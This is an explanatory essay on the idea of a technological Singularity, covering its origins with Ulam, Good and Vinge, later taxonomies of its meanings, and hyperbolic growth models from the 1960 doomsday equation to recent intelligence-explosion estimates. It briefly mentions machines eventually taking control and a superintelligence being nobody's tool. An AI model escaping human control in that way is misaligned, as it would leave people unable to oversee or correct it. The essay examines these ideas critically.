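# The Singularity: the physical analogy and the idea of an unforeseeable break in history

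## Where the term came from and what it has been used to mean

The Singularity is a proposed event or period in which greater-than-human minds take over from humans in making progress. Most people who expect it think artificial intelligence will bring it about, though some think enhanced brains, or people joined very closely to computers, could also do so. Many also claim that nobody living before it can foresee the world that comes after.

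The word comes from mathematics and physics. Mathematicians use it for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for a place where a theory no longer yields predictions, and the best-known example is at the centre of a black hole. Since the 1950s, writers have borrowed the word for a turning point in history, but they have not all meant the same thing by it. Much of the later argument about the Singularity depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

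### A conversation with von Neumann

Histories of the term usually begin with Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), a long memoir in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam's friend von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalls his fear that civilisation might come to care less for abstract science, and quotes him: people's interests may change, and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The memoir became known outside mathematics for the next sentence, which describes a conversation about how technology kept progressing faster and how the human way of life was changing with it. This gave the impression of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

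The phrase is usually attributed to von Neumann. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) introduced Ulam's sentence as a paraphrase of von Neumann and added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam's printed text makes the attribution less certain, because the sentence names no speaker and has no quotation marks, although Ulam had used them for von Neumann's words one sentence earlier.

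Ulam could also have come up with the metaphor himself. A page later he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Like "essential singularity", that term comes from complex analysis, a branch of mathematics. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known. An essential singularity is a point to which the function cannot be extended, and close to it the function comes as near as you like to any value. On the other hand, Ulam remembered von Neumann commenting on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", which would describe a remark about an essential singularity in history. The evidence does not settle whose metaphor it was. Ulam put the phrase into print while reporting an undated conversation, apparently with von Neumann.

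Whoever chose the words, the passage describes a break caused by technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam says that the familiar course of human affairs would stop, but he does not say that nobody could predict what would come next.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of thinking machines entered this history separately. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, argued that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists Turing's remark and, under 1959, a first description by I. J. Good of runaway growth in machine intelligence. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

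The version people still quote is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

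All this takes up a small part of the paper. Most of the rest is about how brains might store meaning, because Good believed that designers would have to understand the brain, or human thought, better before they could build such a machine. He does not use the word "singularity". His argument describes a mechanism but not its speed, since the definition doesn't specify how long one generation of machines would need to design the next. He expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he asked about the machines that other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument doesn't rely on either remark. Vinge made the difficulty of imagining what comes next central.

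### From a rejected story to a NASA symposium

Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Science fiction writers had begun to have practical trouble with it. Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* printed in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. Vinge later said the "important" story would have been the sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. *Vinge's Law*, an article on inventing characters cleverer than their author, reprints his explanation. He had once tried something similar, and John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He wrote that he had extrapolated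 a technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

In 1982 Vernor Vinge took the idea from fiction to a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" there. He thought that things would become very different soon after anyone built a machine with human-equivalent intelligence. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". In a 2008 interview, published by David Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met at the conference, accepted everything except the word. Moravec told him that anyone taking part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible,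 and that he himself intended to "ride that curve".

Vinge first used the term in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", an intellectual change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was writing partly as a novelist, and complained that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between so that the world would still make sense to the reader. He reused the sentence about "a kind of singularity" in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, but replaced the black hole with "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be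 applied", which describes the failure of a forecaster's models without referring to physics.

The novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) came between the two and follows the advice that Vinge took from Campbell's letter. Its characters skip the crucial period in stasis fields, where time stands still, and emerge to find Earth's people gone. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes that the book only implies that the Singularity took place during that period.

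Vinge set out the idea in full at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and his text is the version later writers argue with. In the abstract printed with the copy titled *The Singularity* (1993), he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways such intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people and machines might become so closely linked that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

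Vinge used a comparison with evolution to explain why any of these would change the pace of history. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can run tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran them much faster still would differ from us roughly as we differ from animals. Those minds might well make even more intelligent ones on a still shorter timescale, so Vinge's argument was in effect Good's loop with a claim about speed added. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. At such a point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and writers who tried to extrapolate towards it already felt "an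 opaque wall across the future".

### Why Vinge put superhuman minds before speed

When Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence, he added that he thought von Neumann had been considering normal progress and had not foreseen the creation of superhuman intellects. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he said, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

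His reason is clearest where he imagines the Singularity failing to happen. Computer hardware improves for a while, then levels off because nobody has managed to automate the design work that further improvement requires. People end up with very powerful machines that they cannot improve further. They might well remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In this picture, human designers limit progress, and getting past that limit takes a better designer rather than more wealth. In the interview with Orban, he said that if nobody makes, or becomes, something smarter than a human being, progress too fast for people to understand probably will not happen either.

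So Vinge treated superhuman minds as the cause of rapid progress. This is an empirical claim about what holds progress back, and it could be false. Enough ordinary researchers with good enough tools might produce change that overwhelmed everybody, which would fit Ulam's sentence but not Vinge's definition.

The two also differ over foresight, although Vinge seems to have missed this. In the 2001 interview he said that von Neumann, much like him, thought progress would make the situation "unknowable". But Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue as before, and that kind of ending can sometimes be foreseen. British rule in Hong Kong ended in 1997, for example, and people had known for over a decade when it would end and who would take over. Vinge added the idea of unknowability himself and chose the name because of it. He told *Wired* in 1995 that he called the event a singularity because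 things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (the remark is in Elon University's collection of early predictions). In Vinge's usage, then, superhuman intelligence causes the event and the failure of foresight gives it its name, but later writers often kept only one of these ideas.

### Kurzweil and the popular sense

Almost from the start, some people used the word to mean only rapid technological change. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a Marc Stiegler story from the April 1989 issue of *Analog*, which describes the Singularity as a time of technological change so rapid that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". The passage credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as though they were two people, and does not mention superhuman minds.

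The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005). Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligence, but his argument starts from a trend he calls the "law of accelerating returns". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarizes this law from an essay Kurzweil published in 2001. According to Kurzweil, each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods for the next stage to use, so the rate of progress grows exponentially (it doubles at regular intervals). As a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the exponential rate itself begins to grow exponentially. Any single technique, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new one then takes over and growth continues.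 Kurzweil treats biological evolution and technology as one continuous process of this kind.

Kurzweil used curves like these to predict that the Singularity would come in 2045. This fits poorly with Vinge's opaque wall, because extending a smooth curve across four decades assumes a good deal of foresight, at least about the quantity plotted. The term still became associated with Kurzweil. In 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* presented "the Singularity" as his name for the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as humankind.

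### Three attempts to separate the claims

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment in writing on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, and their comments were followed by Vinge's reply and two weeks of open discussion on an email list.

One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comment was later reprinted with those of the novelist David Brin and others. Bostrom complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, meant different things by "the singularity". He found three ideas. *Verticality* is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is a date after which no forecast is possible, except perhaps of what follows "directly from physics". Vinge seemed to believe all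 three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no Singularity or one about which Vinge was partly wrong. He called this a purely verbal question but wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another. He doubted the third claim and thought it a pity that some people had included it in the definition.

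In the same debate, the Australian writer Damien Broderick relayed a different classification of the term's meanings, which he got from Sandberg. A *transcension* turns people into something more than human, completely different and unknowable. An *inflexion point* is where the long S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to flatten. A *prediction horizon*, or wall, is a date after which things get too strange for us to predict or understand much of what happens.

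Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI at the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, which includes Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The *event horizon* school, to which he assigned Vinge, is named after the boundary around a black hole, inside which no signal can reach a distant observer. Its core claim is that improving on human intelligence will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after that is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as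 a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The *intelligence explosion* school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim concerns the feedback loop, and its strong claim is that the loop runs away until it produces minds vastly more powerful than ours.

| | Bostrom (1998) | Sandberg, as Broderick reported him (1998) | Yudkowsky (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Verticality | Inflexion point | Accelerating change |
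| Greater minds | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence explosion |
| Limits of foresight | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon | Event horizon |

The rows of the table match only loosely. A transcension happens to human beings, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence is a machine. An intelligence explosion is only one way a superintelligence could come about. The inflexion point fits worst. Sandberg later wrote it as a logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the amount of knowledge, X′ the speed at which it grows, r a constant and K the most that anyone could ever know. The speed is close to zero when X is small or near K, and greatest at X = K/2. Someone who calls that point the Singularity is forecasting a slowdown after it. Yudkowsky objected that this is a definition without a thesis, since it gives no reason to care about the date on which change is fastest.

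He also observed that the schools' three core claims support one another, while their three strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that faster minds would make progress much faster than the old curve predicts.

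### Each claim without the others

Bostrom also considered a concrete case in which rapid change would occur without greater minds. In it, molecular manufacturing, a technology in which machines would assemble almost any product from its molecules, arrives without superintelligence. He expected progress that was very fast by today's standards, but he would not have called it a singularity. Human engineers would still face huge problems in designing complicated machines or medical instruments, and several years would probably pass before most goods were made by the new process. By withholding the name, Bostrom in practice sided with Vinge that greater minds are what matters, even though he had just called the choice a verbal one. He also thought this situation might not last long, since either technology would probably soon lead to the other.

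The reverse case is a superintelligence that arrives slowly. In a very simple model from Sandberg, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. The machines pass the human level at t = (X − a)/b and keep improving at the same rate b. If people are at 100 and machines start at 20 and gain one unit a year, the machines draw level in year 80 and reach 101 a year later. Sandberg suggests that onlookers may still find the change sudden, because people notice differences near their own level much more easily than differences far below it.

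A superintelligence would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion either. Yudkowsky compared such an explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in that each improvement in intelligence has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers only half of one, a first improvement leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the process dies away. A machine well above human level could therefore work hard on its own design and still gain only twice the first improvement.

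Bostrom thought that some predictions would still hold even if the other two claims, very fast change and the creation of a superintelligence, came true. In 2008, Vinge conceded that if the transition took years, the people living through it might grow smarter along the way, and then his claims about unintelligibility "may be a moot point". Moravec had told him something similar on the 1982 panel.

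Foresight can also fail without superintelligence. In the nineteenth century the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" in nature and in human affairs, where an imperceptible difference decides between two very different outcomes. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples, including a rock balanced on a mountainside and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell held that prediction is impossible at such points, and they do not require rapid progress. The SF Encyclopedia mentions a similar, more recent argument: earlier generations could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones, so in that sense some version of the Singularity has already happened. But if a change only has to be unforeseen by earlier generations, the printing press probably qualifies too, and the term loses most of its use.

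Anyone who argues for the Singularity therefore has to say which claim their evidence supports. A chart of falling computing costs is evidence about the speed of change, but it doesn't show whether machines will outthink people, and it shows even less about whether people could predict what such machines would do. Vinge's picture is right only if all of these claims are true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

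The term has continued to gain meanings, and Danaylov (2012) collected 17 of them in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that people have used the term inconsistently and that researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims now rarely use it. Philosophers have tried to define it more precisely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a three-part definition: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. That definition involves superintelligence only if the quantity chosen is intelligence, and it leaves out unpredictability.

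Sandberg listed nine meanings in his survey. The last is the literal one, in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time, and he commented that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complained that the word misleads critics, who assume that anyone talking about a singularity means a mathematical one and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The critics have some excuse, because economists and population researchers have seriously proposed several growth models that reach infinity at a finite date.

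## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

Most things that grow never become infinite, but a few simple equations give an infinite value at a finite date. Whether this happens depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity gets larger.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Bacteria with warmth and unlimited food grow exponentially. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) describes one bacterium becoming 2, then 4, then 8, doubling every few hours. Each one divides at the same pace however many others there are, so the total x grows at a speed proportional to itself: dx/dt = ax. The solution is x = x₀e^(at), where x₀ is the starting amount, and the doubling time is always about 0.69/a. The total soon becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date.

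Now suppose that the growth rate also rises in proportion to the total, because each member of a larger population does better. The equation becomes dx/dt = ax², which describes hyperbolic growth. The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/x instead of x. Under this equation, 1/x starts positive and shrinks at the constant speed a, so it reaches zero at a definite time, T. Therefore 1/x = a(T − t), which means x = 1/(a(T − t)), and x becomes infinite at T.

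The quantity x reaches infinity at T because each doubling of x halves 1/x, which takes half of the time left before T. If x starts at 1 with two years to go, it doubles in the first year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The formula is useless beyond T. In this example it is x = 2/(2 − t), which gives −2 at t = 3.

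If dx/dt = ax^p, x reaches infinity at a finite date for any p above 1, even 1.01, so the exponent need not be 2. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls towards zero.

Growth can also speed up forever without output becoming infinite at any finite date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call it a "Type I" explosion when the growth rate rises without limit over time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite at a finite date. They took the distinction from Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Kurzweil's law, in which the exponential rate itself grows exponentially, belongs to Type I, so nothing on its curve becomes infinite in 2045 or any other year.

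Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). An exponential curve has no special point. On a chart it seems to run flat, bend and then shoot upwards, so people may look for the date of the bend. But the bend depends on where the chart stops. If something doubles every year, half of its final height comes from the last year plotted, whether the chart ends in 1990 or in 2040. If the chart is redrawn ten years later, the bend moves by ten years, so a Singularity located this way is "always near" and never arrives. Kurzweil replied that he had the edge of a black hole in mind, not a point of infinity.

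Kelly's argument works against anyone who reads a date off the shape of an exponential curve. It doesn't rule out an important change when the curve crosses a level that matters for another reason, as when steadily heated water starts to boil. Vinge's Singularity is such a change, because it begins when some mind passes the human level. The argument also doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, because people who draw a hyperbola at different times should all get the same date T.

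Neither curve has an essential singularity, the term Ulam used. A hyperbola has a pole at T, meaning that the size of the function goes to infinity from whichever side you approach. The usual example of an essential singularity is e^(1/z) near z = 0. At z = 0.01 the function is e^100, a number with 44 digits, and at z = −0.01 it is e^−100, which is almost 0. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1, while its value moves around a circle faster and faster as z approaches 0. In every disc around zero, however small, the function takes every complex value except 0 infinitely often. Read literally, Ulam's phrase therefore fits Vinge's claim about foresight better than it fits a hyperbola, which is fully predictable up to T.

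### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles, but the three thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and estimated k from the data.

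They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and the exponent 0.99 is k. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, which gives the equation dx/dt = ax² again. The formula typically deviated from the 24 estimates by about 7%. It reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title names Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of day was a joke.

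"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" expressed confidence that technology would keep everyone fed. It said our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". It calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also included, for fun, a backwards calculation that puts the population at one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

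It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the forecast. MacEachern (2026) went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that he and his coauthors had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, always defended the article in print as if he meant it seriously. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter, then had to revise the reply in a hurry because the letter was itself a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster did not believe in the date and expected some kind of regulation to limit population. The article's subtitle is conditional in any case: population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two thousand years.

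The date has passed. The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with the World Bank's estimates in FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until that date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth per year | Actual growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
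| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.8% |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With doomsday moved to the middle of 2032, the latest date the margin allows, the formula still gives about 15 billion people for 2020.

The formula's population totals held up for more than thirty years. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, there were more people than the formula required. But the formula also requires the growth rate to rise whenever the population rises, and that stopped happening in the 1960s. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) puts the peak growth rate at 2.3% a year in 1963 and the present rate at 0.9%. By about 1974 the population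 was growing more slowly than the formula predicted, but it was so far above the predicted total that the formula took another twenty years to catch up. The totals therefore agreed almost perfectly in the early 1990s, even though the growth rate had stopped rising with the population a generation earlier.

Demographers explain this by the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and the population surges, and then families have fewer children. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that people would choose smaller families. But von Foerster and his co-authors did recommend smaller families. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Nobody built a worldwide peoplo-stat, but Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov.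 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

### The same curve through the world economy

Economic growth did not slow down as much as population growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a similar curve to the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, since history includes plagues, wars and financial crises. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than certain, but the fitted model, starting from 2019, still gives a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

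That precision comes from assuming the equation is right, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of output for most of the period are largely estimates of population. The starting figure of $1.6 billion, for instance, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person. Much of Roodman's curve is therefore based on the same kind of evidence as the doomsday equation.

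Roodman also checked how well the model predicted each data point from earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories. The four points since 1990 were all low. A smooth hyperbola therefore underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

Both errors would make sense if history consists of separate exponential periods, as Robin Hanson proposed in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years under industry. Over a long enough span, a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last, looks like a hyperbola, but it does not reach infinity at a finite date. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence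 that another mode might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The evidence is weak because it rests on only two earlier transitions.

Roodman's infinity has a mechanism behind it. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills yields twice the output, and better technology doubles that again, so output is 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input goes from 2 to 6, and output goes to 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold, and it would grow 49-fold in the following generation.

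Most economists avoided this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy. Robert Solow, whose growth model makes this assumption, joked about the difference between a quantity passing every limit eventually and doing so "before Christmas". Roodman finds the assumption implausible, because richer societies spend more on research. But Roodman also points out that inventions take time to spread, and with this delay included, the model gives very large numbers instead of infinite ones. In a version where growth uses up natural resources, explosive growth turns into collapse. Physicists who study such curves, such as Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, interpret the infinity as a sign that the system will start to behave differently before reaching it.

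The demographic transition broke one of the links in Roodman's loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set out to explain why growth accelerated over ten thousand years but has been steady in the leading economies for the last 150. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Once richer families stopped having more children, extra output no longer produced extra thinkers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same point about models in which ideas get harder to find. These models need a growing population to keep growth constant, but growth can still accelerate if output also increases the population.

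This is why some economists take AI seriously as a cause of explosive growth. If machines can do the work of researchers, an economy can again turn output into more researchers, much faster than by raising children. Roodman's curve shows at most what growth was like when a loop of this kind was working, so it cannot show that AI will restart one.

### Looking for the explosion in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that such growth had begun. He argues that cheap computing is not enough, because people cannot eat electronic output and factories still need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily producers can substitute information for other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, an input that keeps getting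 cheaper takes a growing share of total spending. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the inputs that remain scarce limit growth.

In Nordhaus's example, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly approaches 100%, and after about 70 years the growth rate exceeds the range of his chart. In the underlying formula, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so this is a Type I explosion and output is not infinite at any date. Nordhaus therefore had to choose a threshold, and defined the Singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

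Six tests on American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015, gave little sign of an approaching Singularity. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s. The ratio of capital to output was not accelerating, and Nordhaus found no boom that official statistics had missed. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was close to 1, the threshold above which a Singularity becomes possible. Two tests were weakly positive: capital's share of income was rising, and so was information capital's share of all capital. If those trends continued, the Singularity would be at least about a century away.

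The hundred-year estimate is less reliable than the other findings. It assumes that recent trends will continue at a steady pace, which believers in the Singularity dispute. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it takes off. The tests are better at showing that an explosion hasn't started than at predicting when one might.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which builds on Nordhaus's indicators, still found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present" in July 2026. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, is more hopeful than some. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, along with a caution that several more periods of such growth would be needed to confirm a trend. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth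 and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate of 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. Both figures are far below 20% a year, so any acceleration towards growth of that kind would be at a very early stage.

Aghion and colleagues give a reason why rapid progress in computing might have so little visible effect on economic growth. Growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose developing a medicine takes a year of analysis and a year of trials in patients. If computers make the analysis instantaneous, development becomes only twice as fast. Because even an infinite improvement in one step can improve the whole process by only a finite amount, a finite-time singularity in computing need not produce one in the economy.

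### Whether self-improvement could follow a hyperbolic law

Good's intelligence explosion raises the same question about machines that improve machines. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how Aghion and colleagues reduced the question to a single parameter. In their model, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current level. If returns decrease, so that each further gain is harder to achieve, growth fades towards zero, but if returns increase, capability reaches infinity in finite time.

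In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, Hanson argued that returns may diminish because people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this argument at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, citing evidence from the computer chip industry. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density on schedule. Thorstad takes this as a sign that self-improving machines would run into diminishing returns too.

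Growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns, because in Good's loop research effort also grows. Let x be the machines' capability, and suppose the growth rate of x equals research effort multiplied by x^(−β), where β measures how quickly improvements get harder. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls toward zero for any positive β. If the machines are the researchers, effort rises in proportion to x, so the growth rate is proportional to x^(1−β). The growth rate then falls toward zero if β is above 1, and growth is exponential if β equals 1. If β is below 1, the machines improve faster than their task gets harder, and in the formula x reaches infinity at a finite date.

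Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so β is about 0.2. Chips became harder to improve, but far more slowly than they improved. This would support the case for an explosion if doubling chip density also doubled the research effort going into the next chip. It did not, because people had to do the research and build the factories.

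Eth and Davidson made the corresponding argument about software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought. They define r, which equals 1/β, as the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research put into it doubles. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates even though every improvement is harder than the last. They judged from past progress in AI software that r could well be above 1, though the estimates are uncertain.

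The speed of the explosion depends heavily on how far r is above 1. If r stays at 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes about nine years in total, and the early part would be hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, and the explosion never starts. In a second Forethought paper from 2025, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden do not expect growth to reach infinity in any case, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

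Two of Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer with a value of r. The first is the bottleneck again. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and better software does not supply more of them, so effort may not rise in proportion to x. The second concerns what x measures. Thorstad notes that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance. If each doubling adds one step, a thousandfold gain in efficiency adds only about ten steps. Software efficiency could therefore rise steeply while intelligence rises fairly slowly.

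Direct measurements of AI have not shown which of the two curves it follows. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported exponential growth in the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also included a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to ten times the first, so if the first takes five months, the measure reaches infinity after fifty months. Infinity is less absurd here than in the case of population, because it would mean that an AI does at least as well as people on tasks of any length, which doesn't require anything physical to become infinite. But the forecasters assumed the 10% figure, so it is not evidence that the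 doublings are getting faster.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a realistic growth equation has to include a "resistive term", similar to friction, that increases as the system grows. A simple example is dx/dt = ax² − bx³. Growth is nearly hyperbolic at first, is fastest when x is two thirds of a/b, and stops when x reaches a/b. When x is a hundredth of that ceiling, the resistive term reduces the growth rate by only 1%. Measurements from that stage would fit a hyperbola closely and yield a date for infinity, although the quantity would later level off.

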